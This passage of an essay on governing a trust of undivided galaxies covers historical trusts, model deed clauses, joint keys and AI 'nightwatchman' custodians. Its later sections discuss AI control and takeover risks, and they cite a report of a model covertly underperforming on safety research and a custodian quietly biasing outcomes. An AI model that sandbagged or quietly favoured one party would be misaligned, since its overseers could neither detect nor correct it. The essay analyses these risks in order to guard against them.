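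Forethought concludes that power should be widely spread, but under governments that can tax people for shared goods they vote for. It had hoped that superintelligent AI would let people fund such goods by voluntary contract, but it now finds free-riding surprisingly hard to prevent. People might edit their own minds to stop valuing a shared good, so that they had no reason to pay for it. Social pressure probably prevents free-riding only in communities of hundreds or thousands.

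With a trust, nobody has to hand anything over, because nobody owns the residual yet. Forethought does not discuss this advantage. If the future owners vote on a rule that binds them all, each of them chooses between the first and third rows of the table and cannot choose the tempting fourth row. The vote has to happen before the trustees distribute the galaxies, because afterwards the rule would be a tax on what the owners already hold.

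Evidential cooperation in large worlds is another, stranger way to avoid free-riding. If the universe contains many distant agents who reason as you do, your choice is evidence about theirs, so if you fund the shared good, they probably do too. This gives even a dictator a reason to fund it. But the argument works only on people who accept the underlying decision theory and believe that enough others resemble them, so a deed shouldn't depend on it.

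### Objections to a common fund

Pooling does little for a few large blocs. D and E have 48.5% each, so each would gain from pooling only if a shared use were worth more than half as much to it as its own best use. A common fund is therefore more promising if D's million supporters each have private projects as well as a shared ideal than if they all want exactly the same thing.

People also may not respond to the bargain as the model predicts. Forethought notes that people today seldom give away much more of their income after learning that charities do far more good than they had thought. Someone who always spends 5% on moral causes would want to put 5% of the residual into a common fund, no matter how many others joined.

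Smaller groups may prefer their own funds. In another of Forethought's examples, a nationalist values a unit of benefit to the nation at 0.01 and a unit of the universally shared good at 0.0001. Pooling with a billion fellow nationalists gives a multiplier of 10 million, while pooling with all 10 billion people gives only 1 million.

Shared goals could also be worthless or harmful. Forethought's examples are excessive punishment of wrongdoers, which it considers bad, and vast nature reserves, which it considers worthless. A group that has pooled its resources may also be easier to threaten, since everyone in it dislikes the same things. If people's values converge as little as Forethought expects, a large majority may share few goals.

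Compensating people who object to the common purpose is difficult because supporters can pose as objectors. If the trustees offered each objector a tenth of a galaxy for private use, a supporter who did this would gain 100 points from copies and lose a tenth of a point from the shared good. A cautious deed would make division the default, let a large majority vote part of each tranche into a common fund, and protect the minority with floor shares.

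### Two hundred years of Franklin's money

Benjamin Franklin tried something similar on a small scale. He left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, to lend at 5% to young married craftsmen who had served an apprenticeship. He calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 in a century. The managers would then spend £100,000 of it on public works and lend out the rest for another century, after which £4,061,000 would go to the city and the state.

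The loans to craftsmen failed first. According to the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts in *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1960), Boston's managers had less than 6% of the fund on loan by 1836 and made no loans after 1886. Few young men still served formal apprenticeships, and borrowers struggled to find guarantors. The managers invested the money elsewhere, and it grew from $4,444 in 1791 to about $391,000 in 1891, two-thirds of Franklin's target at the original exchange rate. They paid out about $329,000 in 1894 and kept roughly $102,000, which had grown to $4,646,613 by the end of the trust, according to the same court's *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1993). Annual growth was about 4.6% in the first century and just under 4% in the second. At the planned 5%, the money would have grown 131-fold in the second century, but it grew only 45-fold.

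Franklin named Boston's selectmen, its elected town officers, as managers alongside three ministers. When Boston became a city in 1822, aldermen took the selectmen's place. Swett recounts in *Guide to the Franklin Fund records* that a court decided in 1903 that the aldermen had never had authority over the fund. Franklin's heirs also sued in 1891, which delayed the first payment.

Later politicians tried to redirect the fund. In 1958 the Massachusetts legislature voted to end the trust early and give the money to a technical school, when the state wanted more technicians to compete with the Soviet Union. The court refused, finding that even if the loans were useless, Franklin had also meant to make a gift to people living in 1991, and that this purpose could still be achieved. In 1977 legislators proposed promising the money to Boston University, and the judges advised that this would be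 unconstitutional.

Philadelphia's fund reached only about $2 million by 1990. Stewart's *The Philadelphia Bequest* lists rival proposals to use it to cover government deficits or to fund cheap housing, a university or scholarships in the trades. Franklin had left these decisions to the people alive when the fund was paid out, so Boston and Philadelphia could argue about current needs rather than about what he would have wanted.

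### Protected capital and limits on spending

In 1976 Alaska's voters approved a constitutional amendment that puts at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and similar revenues into a permanent fund. The principal can be used only for investment, and spending it would require another amendment. The state corporation that manages the fund reports that it held $91.9 billion in June 2026, including $59.4 billion of principal (APFC 2026).

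The earnings have much weaker protection. Alaskans have received a yearly dividend since 1982 under a formula in ordinary law. In 2016 the legislature approved $1.36 billion for the dividend, and the governor vetoed about half, which cut each payment to $1,022. In *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), the Alaska Supreme Court upheld the veto because nothing in the constitution exempts dividends from the annual budget. Keithley, who opposes the cuts, reports in *PFD cuts leave money on the table* (2026) that the 2026 payment was $1,200, including a $200 energy grant, and that the formula would have given about $3,900.

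Inaction has also weakened the protection of Alaska's principal. Each year the legislature can move some earnings into the principal to offset inflation. It approved no transfer for the year to June 2026, so about $1.5 billion stayed in the earnings account, which APFC points out can be spent by a simple majority. The trustees want to merge the two accounts and extend constitutional protection to 95% of the fund, with an automatic adjustment for inflation.

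Norway protects its much larger oil fund mainly through a guideline that governments should spend, on average, no more than the fund's expected return after inflation. Governments estimated that return at 4% until the 2018 budget lowered the estimate to 3%. If the fund earned 3% and governments kept spending 4%, it would lose half its value in about 69 years.

Norway also avoids sudden changes. The Norwegian Government's *Fiscal policy in 2026* says that the fund fell from above 20,000 billion kroner in February 2025 to just under 18,000 billion in April, and that spending should adjust to large changes over several years. The finance ministry estimates that governments should spend 2.7% of the fund in normal times to leave room for bad years. The 2026 budget planned on 2.8%, and *The Revised National Budget* lowered this to 2.7%. The guideline seems to work because governments keep to it,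 though pressure on it is growing now that the fund pays for over a quarter of the budget.

Nauru's trust had neither protected capital nor an effective spending limit. Nauru, a Pacific state of about 10,000 people, funded the trust with royalties from its phosphate mines, and it held more than A$1 billion at its peak, around 1990. Nauru's governments spent heavily, borrowed against the assets and made bad investments, including a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci that closed within weeks. When Nauru could not repay its loans in 2004, receivers took over its Australian properties, among them a 52-storey tower in Melbourne. A ban on spending capital would not have been enough to save the trust, because trustees who can pledge assets as security for loans can lose them without selling anything.

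Universities face a similar problem in deciding how much of an endowment to spend. In 1974, the economist James Tobin called their trustees "guardians of the future against the claims of the present." He argued that they should spend only what would let the endowment support the same activities forever. Yale turned this into a formula that sets each year's spending at 80% of the previous year's, adjusted for inflation, plus 20% of what it would spend at a fixed rate of 5.25% of the endowment. If the endowment lost a quarter of its value, spending would fall by only about 5% in the first year, ignoring inflation.

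Treating generations equally may be unfair if later ones are much richer. A student in 1800 might reasonably have asked why a poor college should save for the students of 2000. In space, the people who wait may be poorer than almost anyone who comes after them, which is another reason to pay floor shares early.

### The law's suspicion of the dead

Judges and legislators have long worried about letting the dead control property. If a landowner can decide who will own an estate forever, later owners can't sell it or put it to better use, and they lose a freedom that the landowner had.

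The English courts' answer was the rule against perpetuities. In its classic form, the rule voids a gift unless it is certain from the start that the gift will take effect, if at all, within 21 years of the death of someone alive when it was made. If that person is a newborn who lives to 90, the limit is 111 years. In 2009, England replaced this calculation with a fixed period of 125 years for new trusts, and several American states have abolished the rule. The classic version would be a poor limit for a cosmic trust, because if people lived for 1,400 years, as in Bostrom's scenario of superintelligent medicine, one generation could tie up property for more than a millennium.

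The most famous test of the rule was the will of Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797. He left about £600,000 to grow untouched until every son, grandson and great-grandson alive at his death had died, and then to go to certain male descendants. The courts upheld the will because it complied with the rule, but the fortune it might create alarmed Parliament, which in 1800 limited most such accumulations to 21 years. The trust ended in 1856. At 4% a year it would have grown tenfold, but lawsuits and poor management consumed so much that the heirs received little more than the original sum.

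Franklin's trust could last longer because it was charitable, and the law lets charities continue indefinitely. In return, courts can redirect a charity's money to a similar purpose when the original one becomes impossible or impractical, under a doctrine called cy pres (old French for "as near as possible"). A better use for the money is not enough to justify redirecting it. In 1986, a California court refused to let a foundation spend part of Beryl Buck's large bequest outside Marin County, one of the richest counties in the United States, even though poorer places nearby needed it more.

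The trustees of the residual will need broader powers, because people postponed the division in order to find better uses for the resources. If the deed names total utilitarianism as the purpose and philosophers later refute it, trustees bound by cy pres would look for the purpose closest to total utilitarianism. The deed should instead authorise them to follow the result of the reflection it describes, as Franklin authorised the citizens of 1991 to choose for themselves.

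### Where the analogy with earthly trusts fails

Every trust described so far was subject to an outside court. The city of Quincy, Massachusetts, for example, was trustee of a fund that former President John Adams created in 1822. Goulston & Storrs' *Probate and Fiduciary Litigation Newsletter* (2016) describes how a girls' school successfully sued the city for breaching its duties, and the fund's new trustee then also sued the city. If the custodian of nearly all reachable galaxies cheated D, D would have no stronger institution to appeal to. The deed can give D rights, but their enforcement depends on how the custodian is built.

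Earthly funds also earn returns, while the residual is a nearly fixed stock. Carosa (2017) describes a trust that the Buffalo industrialist Jacob Schoellkopf set up with $100,000 in 1928. It pays out half its money after 100 years and half of its balance every 50 years after that, with no end date. At a real return of 3%, the fund would more than quadruple in 50 years, so it could pay out half and still be twice as large as before. A fixed stock of galaxies distributed on the same schedule would be half gone after the first distribution and three-quarters gone after the second.

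Norway's rule would be disastrous for the same reason. If trustees used up 3% of what remained of a fixed stock every year, half would be gone in 23 years and 95% in a century. Tobin's rule also fails. It requires the trust to treat every generation equally, and if there is no last generation, each one's equal share of a fixed stock is zero. The nearest thing to income is starlight that would otherwise go to waste. Trustees could let people use it without reducing what later generations inherit, provided nobody dismantled the stars.

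A deeper problem is that the trustees of the residual could decide which future beneficiaries come to exist. By contrast, when Alaska's governor proposed a fund for future generations in 1976, most of the people it would benefit were going to be born anyway. D could use one early tranche to create enough like-minded voters to win any later vote, just as people could copy themselves to collect more floor shares. The deed therefore has to define the beneficiaries without regard to how the trustees spend the property.

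### Model clauses

These six clauses are a possible starting point. All the numbers in them are illustrative.

1. Purpose. The trustees hold the residual in order to divide it among the listed value systems, guided by what people learn before each release. If holders of four-fifths of the claims agree, the trustees may spend part of a tranche on a shared good. If reflection fails or becomes impossible, they will divide the residual by the original claims.
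2. Beneficiaries. The list includes every value system with a floor share and a fixed allowance for views that emerge later. Minds that anyone creates with trust property add nothing to their creator's claim. An independent advocate represents people who do not yet exist and may challenge any decision.
3. Spending limit. Apart from scheduled releases, the trustees may consume at most 0.01% of the residual in a century. They may also use starlight that would otherwise go to waste. They may not borrow against the property or promise it to anyone.
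4. Amendment. A simple majority of trustees may change administrative rules. A change to the purpose needs four-fifths of the claims in two votes at least 30 years apart. Nobody may reduce a floor share without its holder's consent.
5. Trustees. Nine trustees serve single terms of 18 years, and one retires every two years. Six of the other eight may remove a trustee for breaking the deed. If an appointing body disappears, the advocate names a replacement body with the same function.
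6. Deadlock. If the trustees can't agree, existing protections and payments continue, and nothing irreversible happens until the release schedule's own default applies.

The fallback in the first clause comes from Franklin's trust, which survived the end of its loans only because the judges found a second purpose in its text. A drafter can avoid that dispute by stating the second purpose explicitly. But the fallback gives supporters of unpopular views a reason to sabotage reflection, so declaring that reflection has failed should be at least as hard as changing the trust's purpose.

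The spending limit is small as a fraction but very generous in absolute terms. If the residual is 97% of 10 billion galaxies, 0.01% is 970,000 galaxies. At that rate the trustees would take almost 700,000 years to consume half of it. A designer could make the limit much stricter and still leave enough energy for research and for running the trust.

Two votes 30 years apart protect against a temporary majority. Suppose a faction has a 10% chance of controlling four-fifths of the claims at any given time. If the two votes are independent, its chance of winning both is 1%. But a faction that kept power for 30 years would win both. Even with independent votes, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%. A trust that lasts for many thousands of years will probably face a hostile majority at some point, so changes to the floor shares need each holder's consent. The trust's purpose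 can't have the same protection, because a single holder who expected to lose could then block every correction.

Staggered terms slow the capture of the board. A faction that controlled every new appointment would need at least eight years to gain five of the nine seats, and other parties could use that time to object. Requiring six votes to remove a trustee protects trustees from a bare majority of their colleagues. The party that appoints a trustee should have no power to dismiss them, or the trustee would follow its instructions.

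Alaska's savings were exposed to inflation because the transfer that protects later generations needs a vote every year and lapses without one. The sixth clause, on deadlock, reverses this default. Protection continues automatically, and the trustees need a majority to spend anything new. This makes deadlock safe but attractive to anyone who prefers the existing arrangement, such as holders of a value system that already receives a generous yearly payment. Those payments could therefore shrink by a tenth for each year of disagreement. A holder who refused to negotiate would then receive less than half as much after seven years.

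## Choosing a custodian and making the terms enforceable

No outside court can enforce a trust deed for the residual, so enforcement depends on the custodian. The custodian must be strong enough to stop anyone from seizing the undivided galaxies, but unable to take them for itself. These requirements conflict because the ships and weapons needed to guard the galaxies could also be used to seize them.

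Suppose each of the five value systems has a military strength of 20, and the stronger side always wins. A custodian with a strength of 50 could defeat any two of them, and any three could defeat the custodian. If D's strength doubles to 40, D and one ally have 60 and can defeat the custodian. If the custodian grows to 65 to keep up, removing it takes either D and two others or all four others. Each increase in one party's strength therefore makes the custodian either too weak or harder to dismiss.

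A designer can restrain a custodian by keeping it weaker than the parties combined or by giving it no desire to own galaxies. Human institutions rely mostly on the first method, and proposals for AI custodians rely mostly on the second.

### Human trustees, joint keys and rival powers

Human trustees can respond to arguments and events that the drafters did not foresee, and people have long experience of appointing and dismissing them. But a board of trustees has no army of its own. It would have to borrow one from one of the parties, and that party could withdraw it. Any party could also bribe or threaten the trustees.

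Joint keys make theft harder because a set number of keyholders must approve before the machine acts. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, protects the master key of the internet's naming system this way. Seven volunteers control access to the equipment at each of two sites, and at least three of the seven must take part before anyone can use it. In 2020, when the pandemic stopped them from travelling, some volunteers sent their keys to ICANN staff and followed the procedure online. This kept the system working, but it gave the staff keys that were meant to stop them from acting alone.

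The number of keys required affects the risk of both theft and deadlock. Suppose each of the five value systems holds one key and has an independent 10% chance of joining a theft, and a separate 10% chance of blocking a legitimate release or losing its key.

| Keys required | Chance that enough holders join a theft | Chance that a legitimate release fails |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
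| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring four keys is probably best for releases, since people can retry a failed release but may never be able to undo a theft. Two keys should be enough to stop an unauthorised launch, because a short delay could be fatal and a false alarm does little harm.

Holding the keys to equipment such as launchers lets the custodian restrain D only if D can't build its own. The parties could therefore also promise each other to attack anyone who seizes part of the residual. These promises work while the parties are evenly matched. If D starts with 20% of all military strength, and its strength grows two percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, D could match the others combined after about 70 years. If an attacker needs three times the defender's strength, D would need about 125 years before it could defeat them.

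Defenders' advantage might become much larger. Forethought notes that castles and trenches favoured defenders only until someone invented a way past them, but that a defensive advantage could last indefinitely once nothing important is left to invent. Settled star systems may be especially easy to hold. However, the residual has no inhabitants to defend it, so the same advantage would help whoever seized it first to keep it.

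### AI systems that keep their goals

The case for an AI custodian comes from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and lock in*, which MacAskill summarises in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers train an AI system to understand a detailed set of terms and give it the goal of enforcing them. It can then apply the terms to cases that the drafters never considered.
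2. They store exact copies in many places, so that no accident or attack can destroy them all. A human founder dies, but people can run the original system again at any time.
3. Machines regularly compare the copies and repair any that differ from the majority, so errors don't accumulate.
4. The systems that do the daily work will learn and may change. The stored original can check whether they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them what the US Constitution means.
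5. The system controls the army and police, or oversees the machines that do, and prevents anyone from building forces that are not loyal to the terms.

The third step is easy. Suppose the custodian stores 10¹⁵ bits, and each copy of a bit has a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong by the end of a year. Machines then restore every copy to the majority version. With 25 copies and independent errors, the chance that most copies of even one bit are ever wrong at the same time in a trillion years is about one in 200,000. A few more copies would make it far smaller.

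Most of the risk lies in the first step, setting the AI's goals. Error correction preserves a mistaken goal as well as a correct one, and checking against the stored original cannot reveal a flaw that was there from the start. On this argument, an AI custodian could keep the right goals for a very long time if someone can give it those goals to begin with.

MacAskill instead uses the argument to answer people who think that the effects of anything done today, short of extinction, will fade over millions of years. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, mostly through routes other than extinction or an AI takeover. A tyrant could also use the same technology: if Stalin could have copied his own mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

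MacAskill also describes "lock-in escape velocity", which is a particular danger with temporary custodians. A government that is secure for ten years can use them to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. Suppose it has a 10% chance of losing power in the first term, and halves that chance each time the term doubles. It then has about an 81% chance of never losing power. If the risk stayed at 10% per term, it would have only a 35% chance of surviving ten terms. An interim custodian should therefore have no power to appoint its successor, expand its forces or rewrite the conditions for its own removal.

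### A nightwatchman on every probe

A custodian on Earth could not protect distant galaxies by punishing people who seized them. Forethought points out in its August 2026 proposal that an aggressor would have millions of years to fortify its position before news of the conquest arrived. Whoever held nearby galaxies would also prefer to spend resources on their own defences and leave the punishment to others. Forethought observes in its notes that past empires have held together with communication delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took to carry a message from England to Australia. A message to the nearest star beyond the Sun would take more than four years.

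Forethought would therefore prevent violations where they begin, by requiring every probe leaving the solar system to carry a superintelligent AI "nightwatchman". The idea appeared briefly in *AI 2040*'s supplement on space governance. The name comes from Robert Nozick's nightwatchman state, which only protects people and property and enforces contracts, and the AI system's duties would be similarly narrow. After arrival, it would have to remain more powerful than anyone else in the settlement. To do so, it might monitor heavy industry and check that any new superintelligence was either aligned with it or unable to interfere.

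The nightwatchman would stop any probe from leaving without a copy of itself on board. It would also stop settlers from grabbing other people's resources, creating suffering on an astronomical scale or doing anything that could destroy the universe. One possible way to destroy it is to trigger vacuum decay, in which a bubble of altered space expands at the speed of light and destroys every particle it reaches. Forethought hopes that physics rules this out, but cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that someone could trigger it deliberately. Settlers could also ask their nightwatchmen to enforce contracts across space, and the nightwatchmen might collect taxes for shared goods.

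The control on departing probes is the most important part for the residual. If D settled a galaxy in its floor share, D's nightwatchman would stop it from sending probes to the undivided galaxy next door. But a single probe that escaped without a nightwatchman would find billions of unoccupied galaxies. Forethought concedes that very slow probes, or ones that cannot copy themselves, would pose no threat, but it still wants nightwatchmen in place before anyone launches a probe that could win a race, because a nightwatchman sent later might never catch up.

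### Updating the rules and switching off

The nightwatchmen would accept new rules from legitimate authorities. If everyone voted to ban something, or a physicist discovered a new way to destroy the universe, the authorities would send an update to every settlement. Forethought expects few updates about new dangers, because people will probably understand the dangers before they leave the solar system. Eventually the expansion of space will prevent messages from reaching the most distant settlements, which will have to keep the rules they already have.

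The update channel is also the easiest way to steal the residual. Anyone who could forge a message from the legitimate authorities could tell nightwatchmen in billions of galaxies to hand everything over. Joint keys would help, with each nightwatchman accepting only messages signed by four of the five value systems. A designer could also limit what an update may do, for example by letting it ban a newly discovered danger or postpone a release, but never reduce a floor share or change who will receive a tranche. A forged message could then cause a long delay but could not transfer a galaxy.

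The nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the galaxies had drifted too far apart for a disaster in one to spread to the rest. Most lives in the universe might come later, so only a small fraction of people would ever live under surveillance. But nobody would be left to prevent astronomical suffering inside an isolated galaxy. And a custodian of the residual would have to stay on until the last tranche had reached its owners, however long the schedule.

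### Drawbacks and a condition

Forethought lists several drawbacks of nightwatchmen, including that installing them is itself a lock-in event and that a bad code could last as long as they do. It replies that the code should wait for careful reflection, and that installing nightwatchmen may be close to the least lock-in that avoids catastrophe. The alternatives it mentions include filling the universe with a single kind of blissful mind and letting a wise AI system make every important decision in each star system.

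Surveillance is another drawback. The nightwatchmen might have to watch every large industrial facility, and some people would consider life under such a system less free and less valuable. Forethought would vary the intensity of surveillance, tolerating a few tax evaders but watching extremely closely for anything that could trigger vacuum decay.

If all the nightwatchmen were identical, one bug could also defeat them all. Using different designs would reduce this danger but make it more likely that at least one was flawed. Suppose each design has an independent 1% chance of a fatal flaw.

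| Arrangement | Chance that some settlement has a flawed nightwatchman | Chance that all do |
|---|---|---|
| One design everywhere | 1% | 1% |
| Ten designs, each guarding a tenth of the settlements | 9.6% | effectively none |
| Three designs on every probe, acting by majority | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The average loss of galaxies is the same in the first two rows, so a risk-averse designer who is worried only about theft should prefer ten designs. If one failure could destroy the universe, a single design is safer than ten. In this model, putting three designs on every probe does better than either option, though Forethought doesn't propose it. The improvement depends on the designs failing independently. If half of the 1% risk comes from a mistake that all three share, the chance of failure is still about 0.5%.

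Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all settlements and the whole future, to be far below one. If there were a nightwatchman at each of the 10²¹ reachable stars, keeping the expected total below 0.01 would require each to have less than a one-in-10²³ chance of ever failing. Protecting property requires much less reliability, because if each failure affected only one star system, a failure rate of one in a million would lose a millionth of the resources. The stricter standard applies to failures that spread, including an escape into undivided space.

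Testing alone could not establish such low rates. A thousand trials without a failure would show only that the failure rate was probably below 0.3%. Forethought hopes for backups, error correction and mathematically proven software, but says perfect reliability is out of reach today. It would not trust any present government with these powers, since a system built to catch terrorists could also find dissidents. Forethought says it would probably oppose its own proposal unless there were strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code.

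A reader's comment on a forum copy of Forethought's proposal suggests trying things out in the solar system first. People's resources would increase tenfold, everyone would see what went wrong, and the process would repeat until each person had a full share of the Sun's output, after about nine steps. Ord's figures for human and solar power imply 13 or 14 steps. The custodian's responsibilities could grow at the same pace. People could discover many mistakes while they were still close enough to correct them, though this would not prove the arrangement safe among the galaxies.

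### A night watchman for Earth

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, an online essay from July 2025, proposes a similar AI system for Earth. In its scenario, the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence after researchers have learned how to make AI trustworthy. To avoid a war, they build one together to keep the peace. It would prevent invasions and large-scale bioterrorism but leave ordinary crime to national governments. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the night watchman would warn Russia that the attack would fail and then, if necessary, destroy the weapons without hurting anyone.

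This night watchman would also block premature claims to space. The essay imagines a treaty from 1700 in which England gave up its claims in Canada in exchange for the whole Milky Way outside Earth. The essay argues that nobody today should respect it, because the major powers of 1700 did not speak for later generations and did not know what they were giving away. One commenter replied that everyone would ignore the treaty, as most countries ignored the division of the Americas between Spain and Portugal. That may be true of a claim on paper, but a country that had already launched its probes would be much harder to ignore.

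The major powers would agree on the night watchman's duties in advance and inspect its training for hidden loyalties. Only a consensus of major powers could change its duties or retire it. The rules should not name the United States or China, because those countries may not be important a century later. People today would similarly regret an old treaty that still gave the Vatican significant power.

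If the two countries could not trust a shared system, each could build its own. The Chinese system might oversee the United States and its allies while the American one oversaw everyone else, though the essay leaves open who would settle their disagreements. In another version, one system decides what to do, a second checks that the decision is within the rules, and a third carries it out. This form of joint keys might be easier to build than a single system that everyone trusts completely.

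The Earth version's task is easier than that of Forethought's version, because messages arrive in a fraction of a second and people can supervise and replace it. It also covers the early years, when a seizure of the solar system is most likely. The two could work in sequence, starting with a night watchman on Earth that guards the launch sites while people decide what the probes should carry. But a commenter on the essay warned that any world power with a monopoly on violence comes alarmingly close to global authoritarianism, and thought separate night watchmen with separate territories would be safer.

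### What replaces war

Another comment on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* raises a problem for any effective custodian. Countries bargain today knowing that war is available as a last resort. If a custodian bans war, the outcome of bargaining depends on what happens instead when talks fail. On Earth, the default could be that everyone keeps their present property, but there is no equivalent default for galaxies that nobody owns.

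Suppose D and E are negotiating over 100 units. A war would destroy 20 units, and D would have a 70% chance of winning the remaining 80. On average, D would get 56 and E would get 24. If they avoid war and split the 20 units they save evenly, D gets 66 and E gets 34.

| If talks fail | D's fallback | E's fallback | Agreed division |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 56 | 24 | 66 to 34 |
| The galaxies stay empty | 0 | 0 | 50 to 50 |
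| Division by strength on the founding date | 70 | 30 | 70 to 30 |

D should refuse to install a custodian that leaves the galaxies empty when talks fail, because D would get 50 units under that rule but can expect 56 from war. The third rule would satisfy D, but it rewards strength and so gives everyone a reason to arm before the founding date. The commenter therefore worries that the parties may have to settle the hardest questions before they can appoint the custodian meant to give them more time.

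Any division that gives D between 56 and 76 units leaves both sides better off than war, so a compromise is possible. A compromise would be easier to reach while neither side knew who was stronger. If each expected to win half the time, war would be worth 40 units to each, and both could accept a custodian whose default led to an even split.

### How far present AI systems are from the role

Present AI systems do not meet this standard. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a model that quietly did worse work, a problem associated with its ethical doubts. This matters because a trustee will often have to carry out terms it disagrees with. If a custodian came to believe that D was right, it would still have to guard E's galaxies just as carefully. If it refused openly, the parties could argue with it or replace it. They would have no such chance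 if it quietly let a few of E's shipments fail, which E might blame on bad luck.

Quiet bias is also hard to detect from a custodian's record. Suppose a custodian let 16% of E's shipments fail but only 10% of D's. An investigator would need records of about 500 shipments for each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A custodian with ten tranches to release would never produce that many. Even a long record of good behaviour would be weak evidence about a custodian that improves itself, because later versions might behave differently. The night watchman on Earth would have to improve itself to stay ahead of other systems.

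A trustworthy AI custodian may still be possible. Investigators could test a candidate on matched tasks that differ only in which value system benefits. For now, AI systems could do the parts of the job that people can easily check, such as counting launches and comparing reports from different telescopes. People holding joint keys should decide on releases. This division of labour would work only near Earth, which is another reason not to send custodians to other galaxies yet.

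### Would anyone's claim survive?

*On owning galaxies* doubts that any of these arrangements would matter. It argues that property rights are entries in government databases and last only as long as somebody powerful upholds them. The Aztecs were rich, but the Spanish had better weapons and took their gold. A superintelligence could keep the universe for itself or give it to humans who might later replace it, and the essay argues that it would have no reason to choose the humans. Several such systems might respect each other's property, much as countries recognise each other's borders, but not respect people's. Even an AI that nominally respected human property could persuade the owners to sign it away.

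Scott Alexander replied in the comments that nobody gets anything if AI systems turn out to be hostile, but that companies might succeed in making them follow the spirit of a written specification. Politicians would then ask obedient superintelligences for advice, and new institutions could grow out of the old ones, with money and property still in place. Alexander also thought a chief executive would find it hard to seize control. The executive would have to replace the researchers who train the models with loyal, highly competent people, and retrain every important model over several months without anyone alerting the government.

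Other commenters were less reassured. One pointed out that Stalin took over the Soviet Union largely by appointing loyal people to key positions. Another said that a company might cheat the rest of the world even if its chief executive could not cheat the company. A third imagined an executive who made the AI systems obey the latest specification signed with the company's key, kept a copy of the key, and published a new specification at the last moment. Joint keys would make this harder, provided no one person could copy enough of them.

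The sceptic is right that a claim is worth very little if no one enforces it. But as Alexander points out, this doubt applies mainly to futures where no design would work. It affects the choice between early division and escrow only if one of them makes human claims more likely to survive, perhaps because more people would defend it.

The sceptical essay's last argument is that even an AI with humanity's interests at heart would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it took over. This is a good objection to writing down claims to galaxies bought with shares in AI companies, but a much weaker one to writing down an equal minimum share for every living person, which a benevolent AI might well have chosen anyway.

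## Testing complete designs against one another

Floor shares, tranches and reserves all draw on the same resources, so a designer can't judge any of them in isolation. A larger floor leaves less to release later, and an unreliable custodian makes an early tranche more attractive than a late one. A designer can compare whole schemes by working out what each would deliver in the same few scenarios. The scores below are illustrative and are most useful for showing which assumptions each design depends on.

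### Four designs in four scenarios

A design's score is the share of resources that reaches whichever of the linear systems D and E is right. Scoring by share makes sense if rival groups end up controlling separate regions. As Forethought points out, the future could then have anything from almost none to all of its possible value, depending on how much of the cosmos goes to people who use it best. The scores exclude the 3% that would satisfy A, B and C.

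Whatever a scheme commits now, D and E split evenly. What happens to the resources it holds back depends on the scenario:

- If reflection succeeds, the right system gets everything held.
- If reflection teaches nothing, D and E split it evenly.
- If the agreement breaks, seizers take whatever is still held.
- If reflection goes wrong, the wrong system gets it.

| Design | Reflection succeeds | Reflection teaches nothing | Agreement breaks | Reflection goes wrong |
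|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full commitment | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Full deferral | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% in floors, 80% in trust | 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 | 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.1 + 0 = 0.1 | 0.1 + 0 = 0.1 |
| Three equal tranches | 1/6 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 0.83 | 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 0.5 | 1/6 + 1/3 + 0 = 0.5 | 1/6 + 0 + 1/3 = 0.5 |

In the third design, D and E each have a floor of 10%. In the fourth, the custodian releases one tranche now, one midway through the wait and one at the end. Every design scores 0.5 if nothing is learned from reflection, because an even split gives the same result on any date.

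In this table, the tranches never do worse than full commitment and sometimes do much better, but only because two assumptions favor them. The first is that the agreement breaks after the second release, by which time people have already found the right view. The second is that if the second tranche goes to the wrong system, people notice before they release the third.

### Less generous assumptions

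| Design and assumption | Reflection succeeds | Reflection teaches nothing | Agreement breaks | Reflection goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tranches, break before the second release | 0.83 | 0.5 | 1/6 = 0.17 | 0.5 |
| Tranches, error never found | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/6 + 0 + 0 = 0.17 |
| Tranches, no conclusion until after the second release | 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 0.67 | 0.5 | 1/6 + 1/6 = 0.33 | 1/6 + 1/6 + 0 = 0.33 |
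| 40% in floors, 60% in trust | 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 | 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 | 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 |

If the break comes early and nobody ever finds the error, three tranches score the same as committing a third of the resources and holding the rest until the end. If people reach no conclusion until after the second release, the tranches score the same as committing two-thirds. Staging therefore helps only if people learn something before the second release and can still act on it before the third. A designer who expects slow progress should tie the second release to a milestone rather than a date.

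Somebody also has to look for errors between releases. Forethought suggests that parties to an early deal could agree to void it if a particular future AI model concludes that they misjudged it. A similar clause could cover each tranche. If it let the custodian recover half of a misdirected second tranche, the score when reflection goes wrong would rise from 0.5 to 0.67. Whoever had received the tranche would resist, so the clause would achieve little unless the custodian were strong enough to enforce it.

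Raising the floors from 20% to 40% loses 0.1 if reflection succeeds and gains 0.1 if it goes wrong or the agreement breaks. By this measure, the increase is worthwhile only if the two failures together are more likely than success.

The tables also assume that early shares survive a break, which may be too optimistic. If seizers took half of the settled galaxies as well as all the undivided ones, full commitment would score 0.25 in that scenario and the 20% floors would score 0.05.

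### A reserve and a combined design

A preservation reserve of a thousandth of all galaxies would barely affect the scores.

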